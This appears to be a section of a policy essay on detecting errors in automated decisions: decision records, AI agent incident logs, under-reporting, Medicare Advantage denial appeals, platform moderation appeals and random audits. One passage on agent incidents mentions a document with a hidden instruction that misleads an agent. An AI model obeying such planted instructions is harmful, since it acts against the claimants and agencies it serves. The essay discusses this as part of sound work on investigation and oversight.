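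Experience with another EU law suggests that organisations may fill in the required fields without explaining much. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict content, and platforms submit these statements to a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts it relied on. The sample is small, a language model coded it and Brandes then checked the results, and the users may have received fuller statements. Even so, a regulator that checks only whether each field contains text would have accepted all of these.

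### Agents that act in several steps

An AI agent may search a database, e-mail an employer, interpret the reply and then refuse a claim, all without human involvement. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes three sources of failure. The refusal would look the same whichever one caused it. The system may be at fault, for instance because of its training data. The context may be the cause, for instance if a document the agent reads contains a hidden instruction. Or the agent may have reasoned badly, for example by misunderstanding what the user wanted.

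To tell these apart, Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators get logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system itself, and details of the tools the agent used. Public incident reports usually leave out the most useful material, such as the agent's written reasoning or browsing history, because it may be sensitive. So they want developers and users of agents to keep this material and give it to investigators on request. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was able to examine agents' reasoning and messages for its August 2026 report on an incident at OpenAI. Outsiders can do this only if such records exist and the company shares them.

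Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's records are long and scattered across components that can change or disappear. If several agents share the work, one may fail to pass on a fact the next one needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for an auditable chain from the source data to the effect of the action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The investigator could then see whether the agent that read the employer's e-mail passed on the period of work.

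Replaying an agent's decision is riskier than replaying a calculation, because the agent might e-mail the employer again or stop a payment. The investigator has to disconnect it from outside systems and supply the replies it received the first time. This works only as long as the agent takes the same steps. If it asks the employer a new question on the second run, the record will contain no reply. The investigator can still test single steps, for example by giving the agent the stored e-mail 50 times and counting how often it misreads the date.

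### What the records cost

Storage is not the main problem for ordinary benefit decisions. If each record is 50 kilobytes, a million records take up 50 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. Some systems produce far more data, and *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with traceability. A complete record of a benefit decision may contain a person's wages, illnesses and family troubles, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft or misuse. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But a field that seems unnecessary now, such as the period of work, may later be needed to find a fault. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force that deleted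 the images of people its facial recognition system had not matched, which protected those people's privacy but made it harder to find out whether the system was fair.

An agency could remove the names from its records once the deadline for appeals has passed. Investigators could then still detect a fault and count the people affected, but they could not repay them. The agency could solve this by keeping the names in a separate file that only the investigating team can open, and only for a specific inquiry, though some risk would remain. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that organisations also log who has looked at their records.

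Organisations can also use records of decisions to monitor the people who make them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work with or manage algorithmic systems. Forty-seven said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. But of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. However, the researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, and managers may see the benefits more clearly than the people they monitor.

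If a manager ranks reviewers using a log of how long each file was open, they will learn to leave files open while they do something else. The log then becomes useless to an investigator who wants to know whether anyone read the wage record. The agency could prevent this by letting investigators use such logs to find the causes of errors and barring managers from using them in appraisals.

Some organisations pay for records and get little use from them. In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents said their organisations automatically recorded information about their systems, but only 11 per cent had received outside questions or challenges about their records. The others may not know whether an investigator could use the records they keep. Sixteen per cent had found problems in them, such as missing details, irrelevant material or contradictions.

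Brandes shows that a decision record can pass a formal check without explaining the decision. The format Brandes designed for these records accepted one in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty. Stricter automated checks rejected that record, but they would accept any text in those fields.

An agency can test its records more directly with a drill every few months, in which an investigator tries to replay 20 randomly chosen old decisions and find others like each one, without help from the programmers. Any failures show the agency which fields are missing before a real complaint depends on them. Even if she succeeds with all 20, as many as 14 per cent of the agency's records could still be unusable, so it should repeat the drill and add up the results.

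## Errors that nobody reports

An agency with complete records can reconstruct any decision, but it has to know which ones to reconstruct. If it relies on error reports, it learns only of errors that people notice and are willing to report. This is the most serious weakness of investigation compared with prior review, because a reviewer who reads every case does not need the claimant to act first. As Green points out, a right to later review also puts the burden on people the system has already harmed.

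### Why people stay silent

A person has to get through several steps to report an error. First, she has to know that a person or software made a decision about her. Many of the people whom MiDAS accused in Michigan did not know they had been accused. A job applicant whom software ranks 400th hears nothing, so she cannot tell whether her application has been ranked or is still waiting in the queue. Someone whose post a platform shows to fewer people without telling him may assume that the post was uninteresting.

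To report an error, the person affected has to recognise that the decision is wrong, find out how to object, find the time to do it and be willing to risk the consequences. Sub-postmasters who disputed their shortfalls became suspects, and the Australian government singled out Robodebt recipients who had complained. A warehouse worker who disputes a productivity score may worry about her shifts next month.

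Suppose 80 per cent of wrongly refused people get through each of these five steps. The reporting rate, the share of wrong decisions that anyone reports, is then 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If only 20 per cent can tell that the decision is wrong, with the other steps unchanged, the rate drops to 8 per cent. Making objections so simple that nobody gives up for lack of time would raise it only to 10 per cent. Doubling the share of people who recognise the error would instead raise it to 16 per cent. An agency should find out where it loses the most people before it pays for a better website.

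People who benefit from an error have no reason to report it. In the agency example, a quarter of the wrong decisions were awards. Someone else may report such an error if it harms them directly. For example, a woman can report a threat against her that a platform's software has let through.

### What appeals reveal about Medicare denials

Appeal statistics are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who did not appeal. One example is Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise use Medicare, the public scheme mainly for those over 65. Doctors need the insurer's approval before providing some costly treatments. Software helps with some of these decisions and people make others.

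In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of them, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. A critic can accurately cite the high success rate of appeals, while an insurer can accurately reply that more than nine in ten denials stood.

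Nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million denials insurers would have overturned on appeal. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and s the share of appeals that succeed. If people appealed every denial, the share overturned would be between a × s, if none of the additional appeals succeeded, and a × s + (1 − a), if all of them did. The table shows this range for three sets of figures from KFF.

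| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share overturned | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

The distance between the two limits is always 1 − a, whatever the success rate. If nobody challenges an insurer's decisions, almost all of them could therefore be right, or almost all wrong. Appeal rates range from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS, so ranking insurers by their number of successful appeals would partly reflect how readily their patients and doctors object.

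An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The uncontested denials would then have been overturned no more often than the contested ones, which lowers the upper limit for Medicare Advantage to 80.7 per cent. The assumption seems plausible where a doctor chooses which cases to appeal, but it fails if patients with good cases are often too ill to do so. Even if it holds, a range from 9.3 to 80.7 per cent is too wide to guide policy.

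For its 2022 report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, randomly sampled 247 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts on the coverage rules and, where necessary, doctors reassessed the requests. They found that 13.3 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent.

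That is about 1,631 wrong denials that week. Insurers reversed an estimated 343 of them (21 per cent) within three months, mostly because a patient or doctor appealed. In the sample, they reversed every wrong denial that somebody had appealed, but most people did not appeal. The inspectors also examined bills that insurers had refused to pay after treatment, and estimated that insurers had reversed 35 per cent of the wrong refusals. This figure may be higher because clinics have billing departments and their own money at stake, but both percentages are rough estimates and the difference could be due to chance.

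### Why a successful appeal may not reveal an error

Suppose a doctor requests a scan but forgets to attach the notes that justify it. The insurer correctly refuses on the evidence in the file, then approves the scan when the doctor appeals and sends the notes. KFF gives missing documents as one possible reason for the high success rate of appeals. The patient has still waited too long, but the remedy may be a clearer request form rather than a different rule.

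In 2019 people appealed 7.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than eight in ten of these appeals, so insurers overturned at least 6 per cent of all denials. In the inspectors' sample, only 2.8 per cent of denials were both wrong under the coverage rules and reversed within three months. More than half of the successful appeals may therefore have overturned denials that the inspectors would have accepted. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of insurers, some reversals came later than three months, and the inspectors' figure could be as high as 5.7 per cent.

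Some denials cannot be blamed on missing documents, because the inspectors found that the insurer had demanded papers that were already in the file.

The success rate also depends on who hears the appeal and what happens next. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) examined the largest insurers' 2025 data on non-urgent requests. Insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, an independent body automatically reviews the case. The other two have no such step. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers examine the first appeal more carefully. If so, the higher success rate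 partly reflects a better appeals process, and treating it as proof of worse initial decisions would penalise insurers for that improvement.

Nobody can calculate the two limits from these newer figures, because the rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports overturning 0 per cent of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

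Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The inspectors found no such limit in Medicare's rules. But insurers may add their own criteria as long as these do not contradict the rules, and the inspectors could not tell whether the regulator would have allowed some of the denials they counted as wrong.

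### Appeals against online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can challenge a platform's decision to remove or demote their posts or suspend their accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them.

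The success rate is far lower than in Medicare Advantage, but this does not show that platforms make better decisions. Contesting the removal of a post may take only a few taps, so people with weak cases are more likely to try. Doctors have to write to an insurer to appeal a denial, so they are likely to choose cases they expect to win. Platforms also write most of the rules they apply. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of their decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law.

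Most moderation decisions also go unchallenged. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports that platforms recorded more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. Even if all 165 million appeals had concerned decisions from those six months, users would have contested less than 2 per cent of those decisions, assuming both counts cover the same platforms. Many of the decisions may have removed spam, whose senders have little reason to complain, so the reporting rate for wrong decisions could be much higher.

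Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. These disputes are a tiny, self-selected group, so the figure gives little idea of how often platforms are wrong.

Few people know that they have this option. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) recalls that when the first of these bodies began work in 2024, most people in the EU did not know they existed. He runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which received 23 disputes on its first day and more than 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026. Hughes concludes that people challenge decisions once they know how. He has an interest in saying so, and disputes could also have increased for other reasons, but people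 could hardly have used a body they had never heard of.

### Who reports and who does not

Low reporting does more damage because some people report less than others. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2024), Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg studied how quickly residents of New York and Chicago report problems such as fallen trees. When a city gets few reports from a neighbourhood, it cannot tell whether the neighbourhood has few problems or residents who seldom report them.

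Liu, Bhandaram and Garg used duplicate reports to estimate how long a problem goes unreported. After the first report, the city knows that a tree has fallen, and the rate of further reports about it shows how readily people there report. Suppose a tree lies in the street for ten days after the first report, and five more people report it. That is one report every two days, so such a tree probably lies there for about two days before anyone reports it. If only one more person reports the tree in ten days, the city may wait about ten days to hear of the next fallen tree there. The researchers found large differences between neighbourhoods, partly along socioeconomic lines.

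A benefits agency cannot use duplicates in the same way, because usually only the claimant sees her refusal. But when investigators trace a systematic fault, they get a list of everyone it affected. They can count how many had complained and compare the rate by district, language or age. The payment-date fault caused about 720 people to be wrongly refused, enough for a useful comparison.

Unequal reporting also distorts an agency's priorities. Suppose one fault affects 1,000 people who are used to dealing with offices, and 20 per cent of them report it. Another affects 5,000 people who struggle with the agency's language, and 2 per cent report it. The agency receives 200 reports about the first fault and 100 about the second. If it ranks faults by number of reports, it will start with the one that affects fewer people. If it knows the reporting rates, it can divide each count by its rate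 and see that the second fault affects five times as many people.

A fault that affects many people may still be discovered when few of them report it. If a fault affects 170 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is 97 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁷⁰). The probability of three or more, which would make a common cause easier to spot, is 66 per cent. If the fault affects only 20 people, the probability of at least one report falls to 33 per cent. Low reporting therefore does the most damage for one-off errors, because each needs its own report.

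This calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to report. If all 170 get the same unreadable letter, or all fear losing their residence permits, the agency may hear from none of them.

### Getting more errors reported

A notice helps people recognise an error if it states the fact behind the decision, such as earnings of $2,400 in March. A notice that states only "You do not meet the earnings condition" gives a claimant nothing to check. The notice should also state that software made the decision and give the procedure and deadline for objecting. It should fit on one page, since people who are short of time may not read a longer one.

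Organisations can also make it easier to object. In November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's commitments on Facebook and Instagram binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that people will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of between 11 and 20. Meta will also fill in details it already has, such as the user's name and the address of the post. It has four months to make the changes, so nobody can yet tell how many more reports they will bring.

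Easier reporting attracts more unfounded reports as well as more justified ones. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 80 per cent are justified. After it simplifies the process, it receives 4,000, of which 30 per cent are justified. The agency now corrects 1,200 errors a year instead of 800. At two hours per report, the extra 3,000 reports take 6,000 hours, or 15 hours for each additional correction. Prior review takes about as long per correction in the agency example, so at some point staff would do more good by spending those hours tracing faults.

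People who see many cases can report errors on behalf of those who stay silent. A welfare adviser who meets five clients with the same puzzling letter may suspect a common cause before any of them does. Front-line staff also see many cases, and they know the rules. An agency can let both groups report directly to its investigators and keep their names from the managers whose decisions they question.

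But professionals miss errors too. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems had recorded harm, such as injuries from treatment, that independent reviewers had already identified. Of 266 events, the hospitals had failed to record 49 per cent, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16 per cent, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The reporting rate was therefore between 35 and 51 per cent.

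The staff in these hospitals had medical training and a reporting system, but in many cases they did not regard the event as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice. An agency could avoid this by asking staff to report anything that looks wrong and letting investigators decide what counts as an error. The hospitals also investigated few of the events they did record, and even fewer investigations led to improvements. Collecting more reports helps only if someone has time to follow them up.

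Once investigators understand a fault, the agency can reopen similar cases without waiting for anyone to ask. One case in the inspectors' Medicare sample involved a $108 physiotherapy bill. The insurer's software had chosen the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic, so the clinic appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspectors requested the file. It then paid the bill and reported that the same error might have affected 163 other claims. If it corrects those too, the clinics will not have to find the error themselves.

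### Auditing a random sample

A random audit can reveal errors that nobody has noticed or wants to report, including those in people's favour. Auditors should redo each decision without seeing the original outcome. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin E at 95 per cent confidence, the agency needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

decisions. For an expected error rate of 2 per cent and a margin of half a percentage point, this comes to 3,012. At 30 minutes each, the audit takes about 1,500 hours, or 5 per cent of the example agency's hours for checking. If the agency took these hours from fault tracing, it would correct about 250 fewer errors that year out of 6,400.

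The sample should contain about 60 errors, including 45 wrongful refusals. If 9 of the 45 people wrongly refused had reported the error, the estimated reporting rate would be 20 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10 to 35 per cent.

The agency can estimate the reporting rate better by using all of its reports. The sample implies that it wrongly refused about 15,000 people in the year, or between roughly 11,000 and 20,000 allowing for chance. If investigators upheld 3,000 reports about refusals that year, the reporting rate was between about 15 and 28 per cent. This method also lets the agency correct the errors in the sample at once. With the first method, it has to wait until people have had time to complain before it samples their decisions, so it finds some errors after the deadline for appeals.

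Comparing groups takes many more cases. If 3 of 15 wrongly refused people in one district had complained, the district's reporting rate could be as low as 4 per cent or as high as 48. Sampling refusals separately takes less work. If 200,000 of the million decisions were refusals, about 600 randomly chosen refusals would contain as many wrongful ones as the full sample of 3,012, and auditing them would take 300 hours. The agency would still need another sample to find wrongful awards.

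Auditors make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, a few mistakes can greatly distort the result. If auditors wrongly object to 1 per cent of correct decisions, an actual error rate of 2 per cent will look like 3 per cent. To guard against this, the Medicare inspectors counted a refused treatment as medically necessary only if three doctors agreed. They did not apply the same safeguard to every treatment that a single doctor judged unnecessary, so their estimate may be somewhat low.

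An audit can also miss errors because the file is wrong or incomplete. An auditor who read only the wage record in the March claim might have confirmed the refusal. Auditors should therefore contact the claimant or employer in at least some cases.

### What a sample misses

A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the true error rate is p, the probability of drawing n decisions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". An agency that checks 300 decisions and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. If it makes a million decisions a year, nearly 10,000 of them could still be wrong.

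An audit is likely to miss rare but severe faults. Suppose a fault causes 50 wrongful evictions in a year in which the agency makes a million decisions. A sample of 3,012 has only a 14 per cent chance of including any of them. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would require auditing about 60,000 decisions, which would take all 30,000 of the agency's hours. Reports are more likely to reveal such a fault. Even if each of the 50 people evicted has only a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one report, and people losing their homes probably complain more often than that. The agency should still keep prior review for decisions this serious.

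An audit also covers only decisions the agency has recorded, so it cannot include people who were entitled to a benefit but never applied because they found the form intimidating.

An audit also does not undo the harm it finds. One patient in the Medicare sample had endometrial cancer and needed a CT scan to show how far it had spread. The insurer refused the scan, and the doctor needed five weeks to get the refusal reversed. The inspectors' doctors later concluded that the original request had contained enough evidence to approve the scan.
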